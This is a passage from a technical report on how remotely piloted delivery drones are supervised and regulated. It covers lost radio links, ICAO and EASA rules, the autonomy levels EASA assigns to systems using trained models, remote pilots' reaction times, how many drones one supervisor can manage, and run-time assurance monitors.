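An aircraft that loses its link might not keep to its preset route. A detect-and-avoid system, which finds nearby traffic and steers clear of it, can stay active, so the aircraft might turn away from a military jet sent to intercept it. *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (Diotalevi, 2026) describes planned changes to ICAO's rules that would warn military pilots about this. Diotalevi represents the air traffic controllers' federation, IFATCA, on the ICAO panel.

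When the link recovers, the pilot first needs to know the drone's position, battery charge and current mode. The drone should discard commands that the network stored during the outage. It should also wait for the pilot to take control deliberately. Otherwise, a link that keeps cutting out could switch the drone back and forth between the pilot's route and the preset one.

### How often links fail, and two accidents

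There is little public data on how often civil drones lose their links per flight hour. The Washington Post counted more than 400 major accidents involving large US military drones since 2001 in *When Drones Fall from the Sky* (2014). In more than a quarter of the accidents the newspaper examined, crews lost the link around the time of the crash. That share doesn't show how dangerous a lost link is, because the count leaves out drones that lost their links and returned safely. Some links may also have failed because the aircraft was already falling.

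On 25 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection lost a Predator B near Nogales, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilot's console had locked up, so the pilot transferred control to a second console, which a colleague had been using to operate the camera. The lever that controlled the engine on the pilot's console had been adjusting the camera on the second console. The pilot skipped the checklist step of matching the two levers, and the second console's lever was in a position that cut off the fuel.

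The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why, and turned off the ground transmitter to trigger the lost-link response. The aircraft should have climbed to 15,000 feet and flown a preset route until the crew regained contact, but without engine power it could only glide. It also shut down equipment, including the transponder, to save its battery, so controllers stopped receiving transponder data. It then sank out of radio range and crashed, injuring no one.

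The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the skipped checklist. But it also shows a weakness of preset responses, which are often designed for cases where only the link has failed. For example, climbing is a sensible way to regain contact if the engine works.

In a civil accident near Goodwood, England, in July 2019, the remote pilot of a 95 kg demonstration drone lost control of it, and the kill switch had no effect. According to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace used by aircraft arriving at Gatwick, before its battery ran down. It crashed about 40 metres from occupied houses.

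Under SORA, both accidents would count as losses of control. A lost link followed by a successful automatic return probably would not, because the contingency procedure worked. A drone could therefore fly thousands of hours without a loss of control even though its pilot was regularly unable to intervene.

### Which ICAO standards apply

ICAO writes standards for governments, which put them into national law or notify ICAO of differences. The ICAO Council adopted the standard for the radio link, *Annex 10, Volume VI*, on 1 March 2021, and it becomes applicable on 26 November 2026.

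That date will probably not change. ICAO's *Products and Services Catalogue* (2026) lists updates to the first four volumes of Annex 10 in its July supplement, but none to Volume VI. Fiji's civil aviation authority, CAAF, has adopted the same month in its own rules, *SD-ATELCOM Volume VI* (2025).

ICAO describes the first edition of its link standards as general and independent of the technology a designer chooses. Diotalevi reported in April 2026 that the panel was still developing performance values. ICAO has agreed to publish initial values for specific situations, especially flights over the high seas. An operator may therefore have to show that the link meets the required quality before ICAO has published a value for it.

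Diotalevi thinks delay in the radio link may mean controllers have to keep remotely piloted aircraft further from other traffic, particularly around airports. He would consider that "a major defeat", because the panel had assumed that controllers would not need to treat these aircraft differently.

ICAO's standards for operating remotely piloted aircraft, in Annex 6, Part IV, were originally due on the same day, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. Diotalevi reports that ICAO's Air Navigation Commission recommended postponing them to November 2030. The EU position proposed in the Council of the European Union's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026) supported a postponement, and ICAO's catalogue lists a second edition of Part IV dated August 2026. The 2030 date therefore seems very likely, although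 the catalogue doesn't give it. ICAO's standards for remote pilot licences, in Annex 1, have applied since November 2022.

This changes little for the parcel company, because ICAO limits Annex 6, Part IV to certified-category operations and the company flies in the specific category. Its obligations for the link still come from SORA.

### The AI level of a drone that nobody can reach

When the radio link is lost, the pilot can't approve, veto or override anything. During that time, the drone operates as a Level 3B system, whatever level the application states. Because the AI level is set by the system's highest capability, a few minutes without contact may be enough to put the whole system at 3B.

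Suppose that when the bridge drone loses its link, a trained model chooses a landing site and flies the drone down to it. The case for 3B is that the drone doesn't fit any lower level during the outage. The pilot can't intervene in every decision, as EASA requires at Level 2, or even override selected ones, as at 3A. If the downlink still works, an alert might reach the pilot, but the pilot's override can't reach the drone. Only the definition of non-supervised operation, with "no capability to override", fits the outage. The rule about doubt also favours 3B.

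However, EASA's definition of 3B also requires that no end user is involved in the operations. The bridge drone has a pilot on duty, who planned the flight and will take over again if the link recovers. EASA doesn't explain whether a pilot who has lost the link is still "in the loop of operations", as 3A requires.

EASA's own example is another reason to be cautious about assuming that a learned lost-link function always means 3B. It places a supervised fleet of drones at 3A, and every drone in that fleet depends on a radio link that can fail. Under that assumption, the fleet could stay at 3A only by using conventional software for lost links, and EASA mentions no such condition. In 2019, EASA also excluded fully autonomous operations from its first planned rules for certified drones but included remotely piloted cargo flights, so it presumably didn't think that the possibility of a lost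 link made those flights autonomous.

The designer of a lost-link function expects that nobody will be able to intervene. A learned landing aid is built for a conscious pilot, so it would be strange to classify every such aid at 3B just because a pilot in the cockpit might faint. A closer comparison is an emergency system that lands a small aircraft after its only pilot collapses. Such systems exist in conventional software, and a learned version would raise the same question as the bridge drone.

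On balance, Issue 02 favours 3B for a model that chooses a landing site and carries out the landing during a lost link. It doesn't support 3B for every drone with an AI-based lost-link function, because a model that only estimates the drone's position for a conventional return program doesn't choose a course of action. For the landing model, 2A would be the weakest claim, because the applicant would have to explain why a "strong prerequisite" doesn't matter during a lost link, which is the situation the function exists to handle.

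A 3B classification would create a lot of extra work for the developer. EASA's guidance for Level 3 is still a draft, so the developer would have no settled list of objectives to meet. Unless the developer could justify treating the landing function as a separate system, the rest of the AI-based system would be classified as 3B too. Some of the extra work would be necessary under any classification, though. The safety assessment can't rely on a pilot's veto that the drone won't receive, so the developer needs evidence that the model lands the drone safely without human supervision.

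If the drone follows a hand-written program back to its starting point, this return lies outside EASA's AI classification, like the hand-written route planner, and would probably stay outside under Proposed Issue 03. On the JARUS scale, the same return would probably be at level 5, because nobody can intervene in real time.

This exclusion applies only if the trained models have no part in the response to a lost link. If a learned obstacle-avoidance function stays on and can steer the drone away from the preset route, a conventional program isn't making all the decisions. A developer who relies on the exclusion should show that losing the link disconnects such models, even mid-manoeuvre, and that the drone is still safe without them.

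The AI objectives don't apply to the conventional return, but the usual software and SORA requirements still do. The conventional return may also restrict where the company can fly. A simple program can't detect a football team on the field where the drone is due to land, so the company has to find and check safe sites and keep the route within reach of them. With five minutes of battery in reserve and a speed of 15 metres per second, the drone can reach a site 4.5 km away in still air, but only 3 km away against a headwind of five metres per second. Suitable sites may be scarce in a suburb.

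EASA's scheme therefore makes the simpler response easier to get approved, even where a model that recognises people might land more safely. This is partly reasonable, because engineers can test a fixed route much more thoroughly than a model's choice among unfamiliar fields. A company might combine the two by using conventional software to fly to a checked site and a model only to reject the site if people are there. But nobody could overrule the model's decision, so the classification problem would remain.

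EASA could clarify in the final Issue 03 whether the end user must be able to intervene throughout the flight or only while the link works. Until then, an applicant can describe the lost link as a separate scenario in the concept of operations, listing which functions stay active, how long the drone may fly without contact and what decisions it may make during that time.

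## Supervising one aircraft or many from the ground

Even with a perfect radio link, a remote pilot may be too late to stop a bad decision, because they first have to notice that something is wrong, understand it and choose a response. With one aircraft, the delay depends mostly on what the pilot can perceive and how quickly they react, but a pilot supervising twenty may also be busy with another one.

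### What the pilot can't perceive

A remote pilot gets only the information that the drone measures and the designer chose to display. If a motor bearing on the bridge drone starts to wear out, someone standing nearby might hear it grinding. The pilot in the van would find out only if the drone measured the motor's temperature or vibration and the screen showed the change.

Mica Endsley, who studies situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what will probably happen next), lists several other losses in the National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018), a record of a US workshop. She says remote pilots struggle to work out where the aircraft is and which way it is facing. They also often see poor images from a camera that has a narrow field of view and points away from the direction of flight.

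Endsley also presented US Air Force data in which unmanned aircraft had six times the mishap rate of crewed ones. Human factors were a significant source of the unmanned mishaps, but the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because the two groups differ in much more than where the pilot sits. Some of the losses are fixable, and Endsley cited research in which extra cameras and a wider field of view improved operations.

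### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Better cameras help only when the pilot is looking at the screen. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

Automation adds a further problem, because people learn to trust it. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had participants steer and manage fuel in a simulator while an automated system looked for engine faults and occasionally missed one. Participants caught about 33% of the misses when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it kept changing. Participants who had no other task caught nearly all of them, so people were able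 to do the monitoring, but those with other tasks had moved their attention to the work that seemed to need it.

Endsley similarly concluded from decades of research that as automation becomes more reliable, the person overseeing it becomes less likely to know the critical information and less able to take over. Amy Pritchett of Pennsylvania State University said more bluntly at the workshop that humans are not good monitors. She recommended that whoever is responsible for a decision should have hands-on awareness of the work.

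A safety assessment that relies on both good software and an alert pilot can overstate safety if pilots become less alert as the software improves. Suppose the landing-site selector chooses a dangerous field in one descent out of 1,000, and pilots in a trial catch 80% of its bad choices. At that rate, one descent in 5,000 would end in a bad landing. But to save time, the trial probably included far more bad choices than pilots would meet in service. If pilots catch only 30% once they are used to a selector that is nearly always right, about one descent in 1,400 would end in a bad landing. The developer would have to measure pilots' performance at close to the real error rate, which takes many uneventful descents.

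### How quickly pilots respond to traffic alerts

Researchers have measured remote pilots' reactions most carefully for traffic alerts. The pilot's display warns that another aircraft will come too close, and the pilot has to steer away. Researchers usually count a failure when the aircraft loses "well clear", the separation it should keep from other aircraft, which is wide enough that losing it does not yet make a collision likely.

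Fern, Rorie and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, tested twelve active-duty pilots of the RQ-4, a large military drone. The pilots flew a simulated Reaper through busy Californian airspace while they answered messages and worked through checklists. Over four flights of 37 minutes each, they responded to 261 alerts. They began entering a manoeuvre after an average of 19 seconds and called air traffic control after 29. With a basic display, they sent their final manoeuvre after about 42 seconds. An advanced display, which recommended a manoeuvre and let pilots test alternatives, cut this to about 34. (The paper's text gives a gain of nearly 14 seconds, but the averages it prints are only about 8 seconds apart.)

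These pilots knew alerts were coming, since the researchers had scripted eight serious conflicts into each flight. Williams (2019) tried to make the alerts less expected in an experiment for the FAA, *Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System Detect-and-Avoid Traffic Display*. In it, 32 pilots flew a simulated drone over Colorado for about 45 minutes. Williams told them their main task was to find and photograph burning trees. Five aircraft came near each drone, but only two required the pilot to turn, climb or descend. The alert for one of those two came with a sound, and the alert for the other was silent.

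Half the pilots also had a text box near the centre of their view that repeated the alert. The others had to notice a coloured symbol on a separate traffic display above the main screens. This gave four combinations with 16 encounters each.

| How the alert reached the pilot | Average response | Lost well clear |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol and sound | 20 s | 3 of 16 |
| Symbol, sound and text box | 22 s | 6 of 16 |
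| Symbol and text box | 28 s | 7 of 16 |
| Symbol only | 52 s | 14 of 16 |

The difference between the top two rows is too small to mean much with so few encounters. The bottom row is more worrying because the pilot never noticed the alert in five of the 16 encounters. Williams counted each of these as 67 seconds, slightly longer than the slowest real response, so the average of 52 seconds understates the delay. The pilots had also practised with the same alerts earlier that day, and most of them rated the photography as easy, so a pilot in the tenth uneventful month of a delivery service may well do worse.

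Showing pilots which directions to avoid halved the losses, from about 63% of encounters to 31%. Pilots respond faster when the system chooses the manoeuvre. *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) summarises simulations that Rorie and colleagues ran in 2020 with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. When it displayed directions to avoid, pilots took 17 seconds on average to respond, including time spent talking to air traffic control. When it issued an instruction such as "climb", they took 2.8 seconds on average, with individual responses ranging from under one second to more than ten.

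Most of that gain comes from taking the judgement away from the pilot. A pilot who obeys "climb" within three seconds hasn't had time to assess whether climbing is the right choice. Pilots don't always obey, though. They followed 94% of initial turn instructions but fewer than half from the fourth update onwards, which the researchers attributed to the large number of updates. Some losses of well clear happened because a pilot chose a poor manoeuvre, returned to the route too soon or spent too long talking to the controller.

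### Two minutes at Nogales

In the 2006 Predator B crash near Nogales, the pilot had an alert, a working link and enough time, but still couldn't save the aircraft. After one console froze, he moved control to a second console, where the position of a lever cut off the fuel. NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) records that control moved at 3:32:57 a.m. and that an engine-out warning appeared on the second console's lower display four seconds later. The crew lost all data from the aircraft at 3:35:03, two minutes after the warning.

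In its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly diagnosed the failure. A Coast Guard crew had restarted the engine of a very similar aircraft two years earlier, when a change of consoles cut off its fuel.

The Predator's warnings made the diagnosis difficult. Every fault set off the same tone, and a technician in the control station took it to mean a lost satellite connection. The lower display highlighted several warnings in no order of urgency, and the second console's main screen didn't normally show engine data because the camera operator who sat there didn't need it. The pilot found it hard to tell whether the second console had also frozen.

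The suspicion was natural, since the station's log listed 16 freezes in under five months. A pilot on board would very likely have known within seconds that the engine had stopped.

The pilot also had little training. He had flown the Predator B for only 27 hours, and most of his experience with unmanned aircraft was on an earlier model that had no such lever to match. His approval to fly required an instructor in the room, but the instructor was in a hangar across the ramp when the console froze. When the instructor arrived, he looked at the controls and said they were in the wrong positions. By then the aircraft had descended out of radio range.

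At its *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007), the NTSB recommended ranking alerts by urgency and providing a way to restart the engine without the direct radio link. It also wanted a backup pilot, or someone who could provide equivalent safety, to be readily available during flights. A company that wants one person to supervise twenty drones would have fewer pilots per aircraft, and would need to explain what replaces the backup.

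### A time budget for one encounter

The pilot at Nogales had about two minutes, but a drone pilot avoiding a helicopter may have much less. If the parcel drone is flying at 25 metres per second towards a helicopter approaching at 60, the gap closes at 85 metres per second. If the drone detects the helicopter at 2,000 metres, they will meet in about 23.5 seconds.

The radio link takes one second to send the alert down and another to send the command up. If the pilot needs ten seconds to notice the alert and decide, and the drone needs eight to move out of the way, the total is 20 seconds, which leaves 3.5 seconds to spare. If the drone detects the helicopter at 1,500 metres, the two will meet in 17.6 seconds, more than two seconds before the manoeuvre ends. The drone must detect the helicopter at least 1,700 metres away (20 seconds × 85 metres per second).

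Eight seconds is also a short time for the manoeuvre. A drone that descends at five metres per second moves 40 metres in that time, far less than the 450 feet (137 metres) of vertical separation in the well-clear standard that Williams used. Slow equipment could also use up the margin. If the drone took five seconds to respond to the command, the most that EASA allows for the parcel operation's air risk class, the total would be 24 seconds and the drone would still be in the helicopter's way.

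The result depends most on the ten seconds the example gives the pilot. Replacing that figure with measured averages changes the required detection distance a great deal.

| Pilot's time | Where the figure comes from | Detection distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 s | Instructions from ACAS Xu | 1,090 m |
| 10 s | The example | 1,700 m |
| 21 s | Williams, alerts with sound | 2,640 m |
| 40 s | Williams, silent alerts | 4,250 m |

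The two longer distances are probably a little too long for this drone. Williams' times run until the aircraft starts to move, and they usually include a call to air traffic control that a parcel pilot at low altitude might not make. But these times are averages, and many responses are slower. A company that designs for the average response should expect its pilots to be late in a large share of encounters.

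Standards for larger drones assume much more time. *Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance* (Monk, Fern and colleagues, 2018) explains that the two highest alert levels indicate how soon the pilot has to act. In one scheme that NASA describes, a corrective alert appears up to 75 seconds before the predicted loss of well clear, and a warning appears up to 25 seconds before, which is longer than the parcel drone's whole encounter.

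NASA (2020) also summarised simulations with small, short-range radars. Most losses of well clear happened when the pilot had less than 25 seconds of warning. In the tested cases, a radar needed to detect traffic at 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 kilometres) or more to guarantee 25 seconds of warning. A small delivery drone is unlikely to carry a radar like that, but it could use sensors on the ground or receive position broadcasts from helicopters that transmit them.

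If the pilot wouldn't have enough time to respond, the company can detect traffic earlier, fly where helicopters don't go, or let the drone avoid them by itself. Letting the drone act removes the pilot's ten-second response time and both radio delays. The pilot may still have an override, but would rarely have time to use it.

### How many aircraft one person can manage

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate of a supervisor's capacity in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to deal with it before leaving it alone again. The number of machines one person can manage, called the fan-out (FO), is

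FO = NT / IT + 1.

While one machine runs without help, the person has time to serve NT / IT others, and the 1 is the machine itself.

If each drone in a delivery fleet raises 1.5 alerts an hour and each alert takes the supervisor 90 seconds, each drone needs attention once every 40 minutes. It runs alone for 38.5 of those minutes and occupies the supervisor for the other 1.5. The fan-out is 38.5 / 1.5 + 1, or just under 27 drones.

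If a fleet of 20 drones raises 30 alerts an hour and each takes an average of 90 seconds to handle, the supervisor is busy 75% of the time. If the alerts come at random, three out of four arrive while the supervisor is handling another. Standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 135 seconds before the supervisor starts on an alert, which is longer than the average time needed to handle it.

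Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell corrected the formula for such delays in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). They added waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

With an average wait of 2.25 minutes, the fan-out falls from nearly 27 to about 11. That estimate is too low, because a supervisor with only 11 drones would have a shorter queue. Repeating the calculation until the number of drones and the waiting time are consistent gives about 16 drones.

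Besides waiting in queues, a drone waits when it needs help and the supervisor hasn't realised it. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of one person controlling several military drones, including all the waiting times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because of this loss of situation awareness. Even in a highly automated version, where the person stepped in only for exceptions, capacity was 36% lower than the simple formula predicted.

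The formulas treat all alerts alike, so none of these figures is a safe number of drones. A drone that reports a slightly low battery can probably wait 135 seconds, but the drone in the time budget that meets a helicopter could wait only 3.5 seconds. If the supervisor finishes each task before starting the next, only about one in four such urgent alerts would get attention in time. An urgent alert therefore has to interrupt whatever the supervisor is doing, which works only if the system ranks alerts correctly and the supervisor can resume the interrupted task.

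### One storm, twenty alerts

The averages also apply only if the drones run into trouble independently of one another. Suppose a thunderstorm reaches the suburb and all 20 drones raise an alert at once. At 90 seconds each, the supervisor reaches the last one after 19 × 90 seconds, or 28.5 minutes. If each drone has five minutes of battery in reserve, the supervisor will have dealt with three and started on a fourth when the other 16 run out of power.

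A second supervisor cuts the longest wait to 13.5 minutes, which is still far too long. Sharing work in a team helps much more on ordinary days. Four people who jointly supervise 80 drones are each as busy as one person with 20, but an alert has to wait only if all four are occupied, so the average wait drops from 135 seconds to about 25. However, whoever takes the alert may know nothing about that drone, and sharing the work helps little in a storm that covers all 80.

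The supervisor could order all 20 drones to land or return with one button instead of commanding each separately, which would cut the work from half an hour to perhaps a minute. But drones that return together may block one another or run out of landing pads, and a landing order is dangerous for any drone above a road. The drones would have to coordinate with one another to avoid these problems, so the supervisor would choose whether the fleet lands or returns, but not how each drone does it.

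Whether several drones have problems at once depends partly on where they fly. UPS's drone subsidiary, Flight Forward, asked the FAA to amend its exemption so that pilots at a centre in Kentucky could fly deliveries in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. A thunderstorm is unlikely to reach all three states at once, but a power cut in Kentucky or a faulty software update could affect every flight.

### Field trials and approved ratios

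The largest recent trial was a field exercise in late 2021 for DARPA, the US military research agency, in which one commander deployed more than 100 air and ground vehicles at an army training site. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, by Julie Adams and colleagues, reports that the commander's workload, as estimated from wearable sensors, often crossed the threshold for overload but stayed above it for only a few minutes at a time. The commander completed the missions.

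The exercise suggests that the number of vehicles alone doesn't limit how many one person can supervise, because the commander gave tasks to groups of vehicles, which worked out the details among themselves. The exercise is weaker evidence for a delivery company, since a swarm can lose a few vehicles and still finish its mission, whereas each parcel drone has to stay safe above people who never agreed to take part. A few minutes of overload might not affect the swarm's mission, but a delivery supervisor could miss several alerts in that time.

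Kathy Abbott of the FAA gave a less encouraging example at the National Academies workshop. The US Navy had tried to move towards more autonomous vessels with its littoral combat ships, but found that it needed more staff, and more senior staff, than it had expected.

In the United States, a person may not normally pilot more than one small drone at a time, so companies ask the FAA to waive the rule. The security firm Sunflower Labs received a waiver for one pilot to fly up to six drones at once, according to Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six*. The firm says each drone can fly for up to eight hours a day, so six in the air could support at least 18 installations. An advertisement could therefore cite either six or 18 drones per pilot under the same approval, but only six can need the pilot's attention in flight at the same time.

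Wing, Alphabet's delivery company, has held several such waivers. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver or Authorization* (2023) let a single Wing pilot operate more than one small drone at a time and fly at night. *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2024) and *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) again waived the same rule for Wing. Another FAA waiver (2025) combined several aircraft per pilot with flights beyond visual line of sight, over people and over moving vehicles.

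In each case the FAA authorised "more than one" aircraft, subject to the certificate's provisions, so that wording doesn't set a ratio by itself. These waivers fall under Part 107, the FAA's rules for small drones. Wing's deliveries as an air carrier need an exemption from a different set of rules, Part 135, and a number the FAA accepts under one set doesn't automatically apply under the other.

Permission to fly out of sight is also separate from the number of aircraft each pilot supervises. In September 2023 the FAA authorised Zipline, which delivers medical supplies and other goods, to fly packages beyond visual line of sight around Salt Lake City and Bentonville, Arkansas. A company with that permission could still assign one pilot to each aircraft.

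An approved ratio of drones to operators also means little without its conditions. Six drones patrolling fenced industrial sites may be easier to supervise than two crossing a city. A national authority comparing ratios should ask how often each drone needs help, how long the help takes and how many drones can need it at once.

### Authority that depends on an alert

At Level 3A, the fleet supervisor has authority only "upon alerting", and so depends on the machine to raise the alert. The supervisor could check the drones without waiting for an alert, but has little time to do so. Someone who is busy for 45 minutes of each hour has 15 left, or 45 seconds for each of 20 drones if they never take a break. That may be enough time to see that a drone is on its route, but probably not to discover that its landing model has assessed a field incorrectly.

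At the National Academies workshop, Bill Kaliardos of the FAA doubted that automation can always warn people before it fails. A car's software may not detect that the road is icy, and he suggested that this inability to judge the wider situation might be inherent in automation. If he is right, the supervisor's screen will show no warning in some of the cases where the automation's errors are greatest.

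For the supervisor to prevent harm, the system has to raise the alert, the radio link has to work and the supervisor has to respond correctly in time. If these are independent, the chance that all three happen is the product of their probabilities. Suppose the system raises an alert in 95% of dangerous events, the link works 99.9% of the time and the supervisor responds correctly in time in 90% of cases. The product is 0.95 × 0.999 × 0.90, or about 85%, so the supervisor would fail to prevent harm in about one dangerous event in seven, even though each step succeeds at least 90% of the time.

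Improving alert detection would raise the result of this multiplication more than improving the link would. Raising detection from 95% to 99% adds about 3.6 percentage points, while raising the link's availability to 99.99% adds less than a tenth of a point.

But the three probabilities are often not independent. Bad weather can blind the drone's sensors, weaken the radio signal and overload the supervisor at the same time. Suppose that out of 100 dangerous events, 90 happen in ordinary conditions and 10 in storms.

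| Conditions | Alert raised | Link works | Response in time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (90 events) | 99% | 99.9% | 95% | 94% |
| Storm (10 events) | 60% | 99% | 40% | 24% |

The averages across all 100 events are close to the earlier figures, and multiplying them again gives about 85%. The true success rate is slightly higher, about 87%, because the failures overlap, and a missed alert does no extra harm if the supervisor would have been too late anyway. The overall rate is a poor guide to the danger because the supervisor prevents harm in only about one in four events during a storm, when many drones are likely to be in trouble together.

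In other cases, multiplying separate figures makes the system look safer than it is. A link that works 99.9% of the time may work much less often during emergencies. At Nogales, when the engine lost power, the aircraft shut down its satellite connection to save the battery. The company needs to know how often the link works when a drone is in danger, which a yearly average doesn't show.

The alert rate and the supervisor's response also affect each other. Making the system more sensitive catches more dangerous events but also produces more false alarms. If a drone has a real emergency once in 1,000 flight hours and raises 1.5 alerts an hour, only one alert in 1,500 is for a real emergency. A supervisor with 20 drones would handle 30 alerts an hour and meet a real emergency about once in 50 hours. A real operation therefore cannot achieve both the detection rate a developer measures at a sensitive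 setting and the response times measured in a quiet simulator.

It would be safer to test the whole chain at once. The company could create faults during simulated shifts, without telling the supervisor when, and count how often the supervisor prevents harm. As with the landing selector, 59 successes in a row would give 95% confidence that the supervisor prevents harm more than 95% of the time. The company would need another 59 successes in a row in simulated storms, with all 20 drones in the air.

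## Technical safeguards that stand in for the human

If a supervisor would be too late to stop a dangerous manoeuvre, designers can have another machine stop it. The usual design is run-time assurance, in which a simple program monitors a complicated one during the flight and switches control to a backup when the complicated one is about to do something unsafe. Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup even if the complicated program is a neural network that nobody can fully verify.

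The reference standard is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which the standards organisation ASTM wrote with drones in mind. Designers don't have to follow it unless an authority makes it a condition of approval.

### A simple monitor around a complicated program

ASTM calls the complicated program the "complex function." It can be any software or hardware that hasn't gone through accepted aviation design assurance, such as a neural network or a car computer whose source code the drone's designer has never seen.

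If a trained model plans a route for the parcel drone that includes a turn towards a hospital helipad, run-time assurance handles the turn in five steps.

1. The input manager checks the data. It discards impossible values and looks for measurements that contradict one another.
2. The safety monitor compares the proposed command, the drone's actual behaviour or both with limits that the designer has set.
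3. If the turn crosses a limit, the monitor orders a switch to ignore the route planner and take commands from a backup. The switch must have exactly one source of commands at any moment.
4. The backup, which ASTM calls the recovery function, does something simple, such as hovering and then returning along a checked route.
5. If the planner's commands become acceptable again, the monitor may return control to it. ASTM advises designers to prevent frequent switching back and forth.

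The limits come in pairs, an outer limit and an inner one called the trigger threshold. If the drone crosses the outer limit, the safeguard has failed. The monitor therefore acts at the trigger threshold, so that the backup has time to work. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

F3269 requires aviation design assurance for the input manager, monitor, switch and backup, but not for the route planner. The level required depends on the harm the planner could do if nothing stopped it. If a bad route could send the drone into a helicopter with people on board, the safety assessment might call for level A for those four parts, though the planner could still have no DO-178C evidence. If the worst outcome were a broken drone in a fenced field, level D might be enough. This could let a company retrain its planner every month without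 repeating most of the approval.

EASA is less permissive about trained models, because under Issue 02 a monitor can fill gaps in learning assurance but not replace it. A conventional monitor could also help a trained model stay within EASA's ceiling on criticality. If safety assessors accept that the monitor will stop dangerous commands, they may assign the model level C instead of level B, although EASA would have to agree that the monitor and the model are independent.

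The safeguard works only where a monitor can detect the problem and a backup can also deal with it. ASTM writes this as

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M,

where D_M is the set of conditions that the monitors cover, D_RF is the set that the backups cover, and D_RTA is the overlap. If the monitor can detect a failing battery anywhere but the backup can only reach a landing site within three kilometres, a drone four kilometres from the nearest site has no protection. ASTM requires the designer to work out the overlap and use the system only inside it.

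Run-time assurance is most useful when checking a decision is much easier than making it. Planning a good route through wind and traffic is hard, but checking whether the next thirty seconds of that route cross a boundary takes only a little geometry. Landing sites are harder to check, because a monitor that checks a field for people has to solve nearly the same problem as the system that chose the field. The monitor could reject sites that a map marks as roads or schools, or sites where a heat-sensing camera detects a warm body, but neither check would detect thin ice.

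### A fighter jet that avoids the ground

The best-known system of this kind keeps fighter jets from flying into the ground. In ASTM's worked example, the complex function is the pilot, who is licensed but may be disoriented or unconscious. The system lets the pilot fly until impact is imminent, then has an autopilot pull the aircraft away. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain.

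The US Air Force began fitting an automatic ground collision avoidance system to its F-16s in 2014. Two years later, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his aircraft dived from about 17,000 feet. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive above 4,000 feet. The Air Force has credited the system with saving at least ten pilots.

These results are good evidence that a machine can take over successfully when nobody can intervene. They don't show how often the system would miss a danger, because a list of successful recoveries leaves out the failures. Avoiding the ground is also an unusually suitable task for a monitor, because terrain is fixed and can be mapped in advance. ASTM notes that engineers have adapted the design to small and large drones, but a drone that must avoid people in a park has no equivalent map of where they will be.

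### The danger that remains

Suppose the route planner issues 100 unsafe commands in 100,000 flight hours. The monitor catches 99 of them and misses one. The backup takes over in those 99 cases and works 99.9% of the time, so it fails in about 0.1 of them. If the failures are independent, about 1.1 unsafe outcomes remain per 100,000 hours.

Nearly all of the total comes from the monitor. A perfect backup would only reduce it to 1.0, while a monitor that caught 99.9% of unsafe commands would reduce it to 0.2.

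This design also makes testing much easier. By the rule of three, showing a rate of 1.1 unsafe outcomes per 100,000 hours by flying the whole system would take about 270,000 hours without one. Testing the parts separately would take about 3,000 flight hours for the planner, 300 unsafe commands for the monitor and 3,000 takeovers for the backup, all without a failure. The company could produce the commands and takeovers in simulation or on a test range. Confidence in the combined result would be slightly lower, because any of the three estimates could be wrong.

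Testing the planner and the monitor separately can't reveal failures that happen together. Suppose both use the same satellite receiver, and it places the drone 200 metres west of its true position. The planner may then steer the drone across a boundary while the monitor calculates that the drone is safely inside. The total number of unsafe commands that get past the monitor depends heavily on how many have a shared cause like this, assuming the monitor misses all of those.

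| Unsafe commands caused by the shared sensor | Unsafe outcomes per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 |
| 1% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 6.0 |
| 20% | 20.9 |

If a shared fault causes one in 100 unsafe commands, the total nearly doubles. Better monitoring software wouldn't help, because the software is working correctly but using incorrect position data.

A second source of position would help even if less accurate, as long as it failed for different reasons. For example, the drone could estimate its position from its speed and heading and compare that estimate with the first source. ASTM requires the input manager to make such consistency checks. These checks would catch a sudden jump of 200 metres, but might miss an error that grows by half a metre per second and reaches 200 metres in under seven minutes.

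False alarms also add danger. If the monitor raises one every 100 hours, the backup takes over an extra 1,000 times in 100,000 hours. At one failure in 1,000 takeovers, that adds one unsafe outcome on average, which nearly doubles the total in the original calculation. ASTM therefore advises designers to specify an acceptable false alarm rate.

### Monitoring the operational design domain

A domain monitor checks during the flight that the landing-site selector is still within its operational design domain, such as daylight without snow.

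According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the blog post about EASA's Proposed Issue 03, EASA treats the declared domain as a "proxy" for tracing each output to a requirement. The engineer shows that the selector chose a field in conditions the developer had declared and tested, instead of tracing that choice to a requirement. If the drone leaves those conditions undetected, this argument fails.

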